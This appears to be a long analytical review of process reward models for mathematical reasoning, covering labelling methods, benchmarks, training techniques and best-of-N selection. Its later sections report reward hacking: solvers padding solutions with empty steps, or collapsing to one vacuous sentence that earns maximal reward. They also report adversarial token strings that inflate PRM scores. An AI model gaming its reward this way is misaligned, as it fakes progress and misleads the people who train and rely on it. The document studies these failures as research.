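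The filter reduced the amount of training data needed, but in this experiment it didn't produce a better PRM than the judge's labels alone. The judge could have labelled the full set without any sampling, and sampling takes more compute than judging if each step needs eight continuations. Filtering may help more at larger scale. In a further test, it cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million and improved the results with both hard and soft labels.

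Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering, though the two had performed similarly before. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.4 on a sound step only blurs the distinction. They also tried requiring more than one successful continuation for a positive label, and results got worse as they raised the requirement. This is a little surprising, because a lenient rule marks more wrong steps as correct, but apparently rejecting sound steps on hard problems did more harm.

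The released PRMs use the filter and hard labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the PRM trained on human labels, which starts from the same base model, scored 56.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also locates 68.1%, 48.4% and 56.0% of the errors in the three groups of solutions with correct answers. This is the largest improvement on natural errors from any of these remedies.

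However, the filter discards solutions whose flaws leave the right answer easy to reach. In the bus solution, sampling finds no error but a good judge objects to step 2, so the solution is dropped. The negative examples that remain are mostly errors that ruin the solution. Training on them evidently helps the PRM detect harmless-looking errors too, but it sees few examples of that kind. This may be one reason why the Qwen PRMs still accept so many flawed steps on PRMBench, especially redundant ones.

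### Are neutral labels to blame for redundancy?

Song and colleagues blame neutral steps for PRMs' failure to notice redundancy, and propose including fewer of them in the training data.

Neutral labels can't explain the worst results, though. The RLHFlow PRMs use Math-Shepherd's labelling method, and the Qwen PRMs use filtered sampled labels, so neither family learned from a neutral category. Yet RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B flagged only 1.2% of redundant steps and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B only 3.5%. Their training hadn't taught them to reject true statements. Removing neutral steps from PRM800K wouldn't teach a PRM to reject redundant steps either, because fewer of them would be marked as good but still none as bad.

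ReasonEval keeps the neutral label and gives it a job. For each step, the model outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: positive, neutral and negative. Xia and colleagues turn them into two scores:

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral).

Suppose ReasonEval scores the line "Let us note again that there are 64 pupils in total" 0.55 for positive, 0.40 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. The line's validity is 0.95, above the threshold of 0.5, and its redundancy is 0.40, above the threshold of 0.15. ReasonEval therefore flags it as redundant but not as invalid.

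Xia and colleagues also tried leaving the neutral probability out of the validity score, which amounts to treating neutral steps as errors. This made ReasonEval worse at finding invalid steps with all seven base models, as measured by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen invalid step gets a worse score than a randomly chosen valid one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. With Mistral-7B, the AUC fell from 85.7% to 73.5%. Simply counting neutral steps as negative is therefore a poor way to make a PRM stricter, because it makes the PRM worse at telling useless steps from false ones.

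### Does the second score explain ReasonEval's lead?

If the separate redundancy score explains why ReasonEval-7B leads the other PRMs on redundant steps, ReasonEval-34B should also do well on them, since it has the same design.

| PRM | Redundant steps flagged (%) | Sound steps flagged (%) | PRMScore, redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1 | 6.0 | 61.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 24.2 | 11.2 | 56.4 |
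| ReasonEval-34B | 25.3 | 14.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4 | 2.6 | 50.4 |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 36.9 | 30.8 | 49.3 |

The first three PRMs flag almost the same share of redundant steps, and ReasonEval-7B leads because it raises fewer false alarms. ReasonEval-34B scores lower than Skywork-PRM-7B, so the separate score isn't sufficient for a good result.

Scoring redundancy separately from validity probably does help. ReasonEval-7B flagged about as many redundant steps as counterfactual ones (25.1% and 23.7%), which would be odd if the benchmark had used only its validity score. In the science version of PRMBench, ReasonEval-34B ranks second on redundancy, behind the 7B model, with scores of 68.2 in biology, 63.5 in chemistry and 68.5 in physics. These are at least 12 points above the best of the other PRMs.

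Tests by Xia and colleagues also support this. They compared ReasonEval with Math-Shepherd, both built on Mistral-7B. On 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of them with redundant steps, ReasonEval's AUC for detecting individual redundant steps was 70.9%, while Math-Shepherd's was 53.0%, close to guessing. But ReasonEval had the advantage of training on PRM800K, and its labels came from people, so the third label isn't the only difference between the two models.

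Even ReasonEval is much worse at detecting redundant steps than invalid ones, with best AUCs of 72.2% and 92.8% respectively. A better base model improved detection of invalid steps but made little difference for redundant ones. Xia and colleagues attribute this to developers caring more about correct solutions than about short ones. People may also disagree about which steps are redundant, in which case no model could predict the labels very well.

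### Training on generated diagnoses

Zeng and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by fine-tuning Llama-2-70B on the MR-GSM8K task itself, using errors that GPT-4 had inserted into solutions. GPT-4 also wrote a diagnosis of each error, as though reading the solution for the first time. GPT-4 caught only a little over 40% of the flawed solutions in the benchmark, but writing these diagnoses was easier because it didn't have to find the errors.

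The resulting critic rejected most solutions, whether correct or flawed. Its MCC was 5.8 out of 100, and its MR-Score was 10.5, slightly above GPT-3.5's 9.7 under the same human grading.

The mix of training examples doesn't fully explain why the model rejected so many solutions. About 56% of the diagnosed solutions in the training data were flawed. In the benchmark, 52% of the solutions were flawed, but the model rejected about 71% of all solutions. It may have learned that a diagnosis usually ends with an error, and so reported errors even in correct solutions.

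The new critic made some progress over MetaMath-70B, another model built on Llama 2, which had an MR-Score of 1.3 largely because it couldn't follow the grading format. The critic could follow the format, and when it rejected a flawed solution, it correctly identified the step with the error 28% of the time. It also diagnosed some errors in code and in reversed questions, although its training included neither.

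### Contrastive training

Song and colleagues also suggest using PRMBench's method to produce training data with named kinds of error, and training PRMs contrastively. In contrastive training, the model learns from a good and a bad example together instead of from one label at a time. Agrawal and colleagues have tested the contrastive part with a method called PRISM, but their pairs come from PRM800K and aren't sorted by kind of error.

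Both steps in a pair continue the same partial solution. If r₊ is the score of the correct step and r₋ that of the wrong one, the loss is

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss gets smaller as the gap between the scores grows.

Suppose the PRM gives 0.85 to a proper simplification of 16/64 and 0.80 to one that invalidly cancels the sixes. Ordinary training would push the second score strongly towards 0. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this can also lower the scores of sound steps that look similar, and that choosing between steps depends on ranking them correctly. But correct ranking isn't enough for a benchmark that requires a verdict on each step, because both steps would still pass a threshold of 0.5. Their method reduces missed errors only because widening the gap between the scores tends to push bad steps below the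 threshold.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers increased the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from a solution and treating them as wrong continuations of an earlier point, a technique they call *temporal lookahead*. The later step is usually true and relevant but comes too soon, so the PRM has to check whether the preceding steps justify it.

Some of these negative labels must be wrong, since many solutions have steps that could come in either order. The researchers also dropped pairs in which the original PRM scored the wrong step higher, because such pairs made training unstable. As a result, the PRM wasn't trained on the errors it was worst at detecting. Training used about 12,000 of the original pairs, or 132,000 with lookahead.

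The table gives the PRMScore for each kind of flaw before and after training.

| Flaw | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 12,000 labelled pairs | 132,000 pairs with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 49.1 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 55.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Counterfactual step | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| Step contradiction | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Domain inconsistency | 66.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
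| Confident error | 78.5 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| Missing prerequisite | 57.7 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Deception | 69.1 | 69.8 | 70.1 |

Detection of circular reasoning improved most, by 11 points, and detection of missing prerequisites and redundancy improved by 4 to 5 points each. These were the original PRM's three weakest categories. Scores for contradictions, domain inconsistency and deception hardly changed, and detection of confident errors got worse. The smaller set of pairs had already brought most of the gain on circular reasoning, so that gain is weak evidence that lookahead helps detect arguments that state their conclusion too early.

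The PRM also became stricter in general, but random extra flags wouldn't produce these results. If the original PRM had flagged another 15% of steps at random, its score on circular reasoning would have stayed at about 55. A stricter threshold might have achieved part of the gain, because the original PRM's low scores carry some information about which steps are flawed. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two PRMs over a range of thresholds and found that PRISM gave the better trade-off overall, but they didn't compare them for each kind of flaw.

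Over the whole benchmark, the new PRM flags 52.9% of wrong steps, up from 30.7% for the original, but accepts 87.3% of sound steps, down from 95.4%. In 1,000 steps, it finds about 84 errors instead of 48 and raises about 107 false alarms instead of 39, so each additional error found comes with about two additional false alarms. The MCC rises from 0.34 to 0.37, a much smaller improvement than the drop in missed errors suggests.

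### Natural errors

Agrawal and colleagues state that PRISM improved the F1 score on both PRMBench and ProcessBench, but their detailed results show no overall gain on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural. Between the original PRM and the last training round they list, average F1 on ProcessBench fell from about 73 to 72. The score rose slightly on GSM8K, from 81.8 to 82.4, stayed almost the same on MATH, and fell on the two olympiad-level sets.

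On OlympiadBench, the PRM located 58.5% of errors, up from 54.6%, but accepted 72.6% of sound solutions, down from 85.5%. For natural errors, the training seems mainly to have made the PRM stricter. A lower threshold might let it accept more sound solutions again. A developer who looked only at PRMBench would have overestimated the benefit.

There are two possible reasons for the difference. PRMBench and the training pairs both draw on PRM800K, so the PRM may have become better at judging that style of solution. Circular reasoning, where the PRM improved most, may also be rare among natural errors. Comparing the two benchmarks can't settle this, because ProcessBench doesn't label its errors by type.

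### Training on named errors

Two projects have come closer to the other half of Song and colleagues' suggestion, which is to train PRMs on named kinds of error. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) presents PathFinder-PRM, whose training includes types of error, and tests it on PRMBench and ProcessBench. The medical PRM from *MedPRMBench* was also trained on named kinds of error, but it still caught only about half of missing prerequisites.

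The medical result suggests that examples alone won't fix every type of error that models miss. To notice a missing prerequisite, a critic has to work out what should have been there, and a PRM that produces a score in a single pass may have little computation available for that.

### PRMs that write before they score

Some newer PRMs write out an analysis of each step before judging it, as *R-PRM* proposes. Agrawal and colleagues report PRMBench results for two such PRMs, ThinkPRM-7B and GenPRM-7B. The last column is again the share of wrong steps flagged minus the share of sound steps flagged.

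| Critic | Wrong steps flagged (%) | Sound steps accepted (%) | PRMScore | Lead over guessing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.7 | 95.4 | 65.5 | 26 |
| Same PRM after PRISM | 52.9 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 40 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 50.9 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 34 |
| GenPRM-7B | 73.9 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 82.9 | 66.8 | 41 |

The figures only partly support Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that PRMs of both kinds give too much credit to wrong steps. ThinkPRM misses half of the wrong steps, but it accepts only 78% of all steps, although 84% are correct. GenPRM rejects almost half of the correct steps, so it is too strict. Writing an analysis seems to reduce the bias towards accepting steps, but it doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts. These overall figures also don't show whether writing an analysis helps with missing conditions, where one would expect it to help most.

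PRISM brought a 7-billion-parameter PRM to within 0.2 points of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 68.2. That is also close to the scores of the best proprietary models that Song and colleagues tested. Those models and o1-preview, which scored highest on MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben in 2024, are now well behind the frontier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best critics can do today.

### Labels that a program can check

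Pisano and Navigli avoid both sampling and human judgement by using planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving boxes through a warehouse. A formal language defines which moves are possible, so a program can work out the consequences of each one exactly. They labelled about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems this way, with five grades:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current position | 0 |
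| Possible, but the goal can no longer be reached | 0.25 |
| Possible, but the best plan then has to return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Possible and useful, but not part of a shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

These grades separate a wasteful step from an invalid one, a distinction PRMs can't learn from a single yes-or-no label. Pisano and Navigli criticise sampled labels for measuring usefulness instead of correctness, but their own scale mostly measures usefulness too, because only the lowest grade means that a move breaks the rules. However, a planner calculates their grades exactly, while sampled labels depend on how good a model is at finishing the solution.

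Adding this data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved PRMs on mathematics and, more clearly, on other kinds of reasoning. Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL, which did better than mathematical PRMs of its size on the natural errors in LSR-Ben, appears to come from this work. The method takes little compute because it needs no sampling from language models. But planning puzzles come with all their rules stated, so training on them probably does little to help a PRM detect when a solution relies on an unstated condition.

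## Do these failures matter when a critic selects or trains a model?

Results with weaker solvers (the models that write the solutions) suggest that PRMs that are better at finding flawed steps are also better at picking solutions. PRMBench's own selection test showed little sign of this link, but the PRMs in that test all picked about equally well, so it could hardly have detected one. Training is riskier than selection because the solver can learn to produce whatever its critic overrates.

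### Picking the best of eight solutions

*Best-of-N* means sampling N solutions and keeping the one the critic scores highest. Song and colleagues had QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Qwen, write eight solutions to each question. Each PRM scored every step, and the researchers kept the solution whose step scores had the highest product. The table shows how often that solution had the right final answer.

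| PRM | MATH (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Average (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 90.0 | 60.1 | 75.1 | 65.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 88.6 | 60.0 | 74.3 | 47.0 |
| MATHMinos-7B | 88.3 | 59.1 | 73.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88.0 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 87.6 | 58.5 | 73.0 | 54.2 |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 87.4 | 58.3 | 72.8 | 52.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.0 | 58.4 | 72.7 | 60.1 |

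Math-Shepherd has the lowest PRMScore of the seven but comes second at selection, while the Qwen PRM has the highest PRMScore and comes fourth. But on 1,000 questions, half from each dataset, Math-Shepherd would pick only about nine more right answers than the Qwen PRM.

### How well do the two rankings agree?

Song and colleagues compare the rankings with *Somers' D*. For every pair of PRMs, one checks whether the PRM with the higher PRMScore also selects better. If there are no ties,

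D = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Seven PRMs form 21 pairs. The two rankings agree on the order of 10 pairs and disagree on 11, so D = (10 − 11)/21 = −0.05.

Seven PRMs are too few to support Song and colleagues' reading of this result as evidence that step-level and outcome-level evaluation are inconsistent. If a single pair of PRMs had been ranked in the opposite order, D would have been +0.05. Two unrelated rankings of seven models typically give a D about 0.3 from zero, so −0.05 doesn't rule out a moderate link in either direction.

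The paper's full results cover 13 PRMs and add two easier datasets, GSM8K and MMLU. In these results, 50 pairs agree and 28 disagree, so D is 0.28. D is positive on all four datasets, from 0.19 on MMLU to 0.50 on GSM8K. Math-Shepherd is in 10 of the 28 pairs that disagree, and without it D would be 0.45. Dropping an outlier after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but it shows how much the well-known mismatch depends on one PRM.

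For 13 prompted models, D is −0.15. This result is even less certain because Song and colleagues used only 200 questions from each dataset. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first on both PRMScore and selection, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had the second-highest PRMScore but tied for last at selection.

### Why the PRMs look so similar

Across all four datasets, the 13 PRMs picked a right answer on 82.6% to 84.4% of questions. On GSM8K, every PRM scored above 95% and had little room to improve, since at least one of the eight solutions was right on 98.9% of questions. The PRMs had much more room to improve on OlympiadBench, where the best one reached 60.5% and a perfect selector would have reached 79.8%.

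Song and colleagues don't report how often a randomly chosen solution was right, a baseline that would show how much the PRMs contributed. MetaMath-7B gives a rough estimate of that baseline, because its verdicts on PRMBench were no better than blind guessing. It picked a right answer on 80.9% of the questions in the smaller sample, and 11 of the other 12 prompted models scored between 80.4% and 82.2%. Most of these models probably did little better than choosing at random.

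The majority-vote baseline doesn't help much either. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave only 71.8% on MATH, about 15 points below the weakest PRM in the table. Voting normally does at least as well as a random pick, so equivalent answers written differently may have been counted as separate answers.

The solver, QwQ, is a reasoning model, which may also have made selection harder. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that existing reward models give unreliable scores when applied to reasoning models.

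Multiplying the step scores may have added to the problem, because it is biased against long solutions, which *StrictPRMBench* (2026) describes as an established bias. If a PRM gives 0.95 to every step of a sound 40-step solution, the product is 0.13. A 20-step solution with one bad step at 0.50 and the rest at 0.95 gets 0.19, so the flawed solution ranks higher.

### Selection with weaker solvers

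The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports a more informative experiment, which compares six PRMs on 500 MATH problems with two weaker solvers, a Mistral model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment uses the PRMs for best-of-8 selection and to guide two kinds of search. *Beam search* keeps the few most promising partial solutions after each step, and *Monte Carlo tree search* explores many branches and returns to the ones that look best. The table gives final-answer accuracy, with PRMScores added from Song and colleagues.

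| PRM | PRMScore | ProcessBench score, MATH | Best-of-8: Mistral / Qwen (%) | Tree search: Mistral / Qwen (%) | Beam search: Mistral / Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 23.4 | 40.0 / 79.2 | 41.0 / 77.6 | 41.2 / 79.4 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 36.5 | 42.4 / 77.2 | 45.6 / 75.6 | 43.2 / 79.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 45.9 | 48.0 / 80.6 | 49.6 / 81.8 | 51.0 / 80.4 |
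| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 47.2 | 49.6 / 80.0 | 54.2 / 81.6 | 53.2 / 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | not tested | 66.5 | 44.2 / 81.0 | 49.6 / 82.2 | 47.0 / 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 77.1 | 48.0 / 82.8 | 51.2 / 82.8 | 49.0 / 81.2 |

The choice of PRM mattered more when the solver was weaker. The gap between the best and worst PRM at best-of-8 was 9.6 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Qwen. It was 3.4 points for QwQ on MATH in Song and colleagues' test, even though that test compared 13 PRMs.

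PRMScore also predicts these results fairly well. For the five PRMs with a PRMScore, Somers' D is between 0.6 and 0.8 for all six combinations of solver and method. The sample is very small, though, and the result depends on the corrected Skywork scores. With the older scores, D would lie between −0.2 and 0. The Mistral results may also understate how well Math-Shepherd works, because its developers had used it to train the Mistral solver. That solver may already have learned to write solutions that Math-Shepherd scores highly, in which case the scores would do little to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

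ProcessBench scores predicted the best PRM less reliably. Skywork-PRM-7B has only a middling ProcessBench score but came first in four of the six combinations. The survey concludes that developers should test a PRM directly on its intended task, and that the ranking can change with the solver.

### Two explanations for the mismatch

Song and colleagues argue that selection doesn't measure step-level skill. Best-of-N counts only final answers, so a critic gets full credit for picking the bus solution with the cancelled digits. If all eight solutions reach 3/4, any choice gets full credit, so a critic that notices the error scores no higher than one that prefers the invalid solution.

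PRMBench may also measure abilities that selection doesn't need. A redundant step leaves the answer unchanged, so a critic that can't detect redundancy may still pick well. Selection also depends only on how solutions compare with one another, so a PRM with a positive-label bias will make the same choices as an unbiased one if it ranks the solutions in the same order. Math-Shepherd's low scores for sound steps reduce its PRMScore, but best-of-8 has no threshold that would turn those low scores into mistakes.

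Both explanations are probably partly right. For someone who only wants the final answer, a best-of-N test with their own solver is more useful than a PRMScore. Step-level skill matters more if people will read the chosen solution, or if another model will learn from it.

### Scores for unfinished solutions

Tree search relies more on individual step scores because the critic decides which partial solutions to continue. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search did not beat best-of-N, although it used more compute. The methods that relied on the PRM being accurate at every step did significantly worse. The methods that did better either used only the PRM's score for finished solutions or tolerated some low-scoring steps.

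This suggests that errors in step scores do more harm when a PRM guides search than when it chooses between finished solutions. *R-PRM*, however, reports gains in guided search and attributes them to more accurate step scores. The two results are compatible if most PRMs are too unreliable for search but better ones can help.

Even in best-of-N, choosing from more solutions can reveal that a critic is weak. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reproduces results in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama solver's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 73.0% when RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B chose from 64 solutions instead of 4, but fell from 66.4% to 65.6% when Math-Shepherd did the choosing. A larger set is more likely to contain a good solution, but also one that the critic overrates.

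### Training a solver to please its critic

In selection, the critic chooses among solutions the solver would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the solver to raise its scores, so training can find weaknesses in the critic that ordinary solutions rarely expose.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, using a reward for each right answer plus the PRM's score for every step. The model ended up less accurate than one trained only on the reward for right answers, and its solutions grew longer and filled up with pointless steps.

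One problem was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The solver wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which contain no mathematics, and the PRM scored the first five steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps, each a single word or an emoji, scored lower but still above zero, so each one added to the total, which reached 146.42. A perfect ten-step solution can total at most 10.

Adding up the scores made this possible. Suppose a solver appends ten redundant steps to the bus solution and the PRM gives each of them 0.90:

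| Version | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three steps | 2.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| With ten redundant steps | 11.55 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Padding more than quadruples the sum of the step scores, reduces their product and leaves the lowest score unchanged. Gao and colleagues solved the problem by capping the rewards. In one version, they subtract a threshold from each score and replace any positive result with zero, so bad steps lower the total reward but good steps don't raise it. This stabilised training for several models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

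*Stop Summation*, a 2025 paper, also attributes the problem to summing step scores and uses the lowest score instead. With this change, training on PRM scores gave results similar to training on rewards from checked answers. Song and colleagues found that the paper's PRM, Pure-PRM-7B, flagged only 5.2% of redundant steps, close to its false-alarm rate of 4.8%. A PRM that can't detect redundancy may therefore still be usable for training, as long as extra steps earn no extra reward.

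### PRMs under attack

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs under increasing pressure. They began by having GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four of the edits preserve the reasoning, and the other four should make a critic lower its score. The table shows the average change in reward. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and are the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and the last step's score for Skywork.

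| Edit | Should the reward fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| New order within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
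| Question removed | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs' scores stayed about the same when only the wording changed, as they should. The PRMs were much less consistent at detecting corrupted reasoning. The Qwen PRM's scores hardly changed when the question was missing, and Skywork often accepted invented assumptions.

The figures for unrelated questions are hard to trust. According to the paper's main text, Skywork's reward typically fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changed, but the averages in the table show a larger drop for Qwen than for Skywork. Some of the invented assumptions are also not clear errors. In the published example, GPT-4o added "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step about remainders. If nothing later depends on that assumption, the rest of the solution may still be valid.

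Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen PRM. Its reward fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question changed, even though the solution read just as fluently as before.

For the second test, the researchers searched for strings of tokens that raise the reward of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The strings were mostly connecting words like "Therefore" and formatting marks. A string of 100 tokens raised Skywork-PRM-1.5B's average reward on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's reward only from 0.32 to 0.38, and it slightly lowered the Qwen PRM's reward. Each figure comes from only eight solutions.

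### High rewards, almost no right answers

In the last test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as its only reward, once using Skywork-PRM-1.5B and once using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The solver had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so no step receives a low score.

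The ICML 2026 summary of *Reward Under Attack* describes near-perfect scores alongside accuracy below 4%, but these results come from different runs. The perfect score comes from the Qwen run and the 3% to 4% accuracy from the Skywork run, though the rewards were misleading in both.

The researchers reworded the trained solver's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They attribute 43% of the gain to style, because rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained. The other 57% remained, but it can hardly reflect better mathematics, because the solver still got almost every problem wrong.

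This result also shows a limit of testing PRMs on ordinary solutions. In the first test, rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's reward by only 0.02, but a sensitivity to style that is negligible in ordinary text can become important once a solver is trained to exploit it.

The experiment was harsh because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of them. Even a perfect critic would have had few sound solutions to reward, and the solver lost nothing by giving up on the right answer. The runs show that both PRMs can be exploited, but they don't show how often this would happen with easier problems or with a reward for right answers.

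### Would PRMBench have revealed these weaknesses?

The padding that Gao and colleagues found closely resembles the errors in PRMBench's redundancy category. Most PRMs score barely above chance in that category, so a developer who checked that score before summing step rewards would have had good reason to worry.

PRMBench has no counterpart to the empty opening sentence, and it often gives harmless remarks positive labels. A PRM could match every label in PRMBench and still give the sentence the highest score. None of the nine categories tests whether a PRM notices that a solution has made no progress.

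The Skywork run is harder to classify. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solver's output as elaborate but flawed, which most resembles PRMBench's confident errors and deception categories. Skywork-PRM-1.5B scores 66.5 and 63.3 in those categories, compared with 61.1 overall, so its PRMBench results wouldn't have identified them as a particular weakness. GPT-4o wrote the errors in those categories to fool readers in general, whereas a solver in training gets thousands of attempts against one particular critic.

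### Do better scores lead to better training?

None of these studies runs the most direct test, which would be to train the same solver with several PRMs and compare the results with their PRMScores. A rough comparison is possible between Pure-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, because their PRMScores are almost equal (65.3 and 65.5) and both projects used the lowest step score. Training with one produced a capable solver, while training with the other produced a solver that wrote one empty sentence. The difference must come largely from something PRMScore doesn't measure, such as the difficulty of the problems or whether right answers also earned a reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists a small share of checked-answer rewards as part of the method behind Pure-PRM-7B.

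Research on general reward models, which judge whole responses to all kinds of requests, also suggests that training results are harder to predict than selection results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict best-of-N results, but that training results also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and success in training. Accuracy on prompts similar to those used in training was a better predictor.

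Checking a critic's reasons may help predict how well it trains other models. *R-Align* (2026) compares two ways of scoring reward models that write an explanation before their verdict. Accuracy on the verdict alone correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the models trained using them, while a score that also counted whether the explanation was sound correlated at 0.95. These reward models were not mathematical critics, but the result supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to base half of the MR-Score on the reason given for an error.

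Several newer training methods don't rely on the PRM alone. PAPO, for example, first checks the final answer and uses step-level judgements only to compare solutions that got it right. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, training on PRM scores alone had collapsed in the same setup. The empty opening sentence would get no reward under this scheme. The critic would still need to judge steps well enough to prefer a bus solution that simplifies 16/64 properly over one that strikes out the sixes, because both reach the correct answer.
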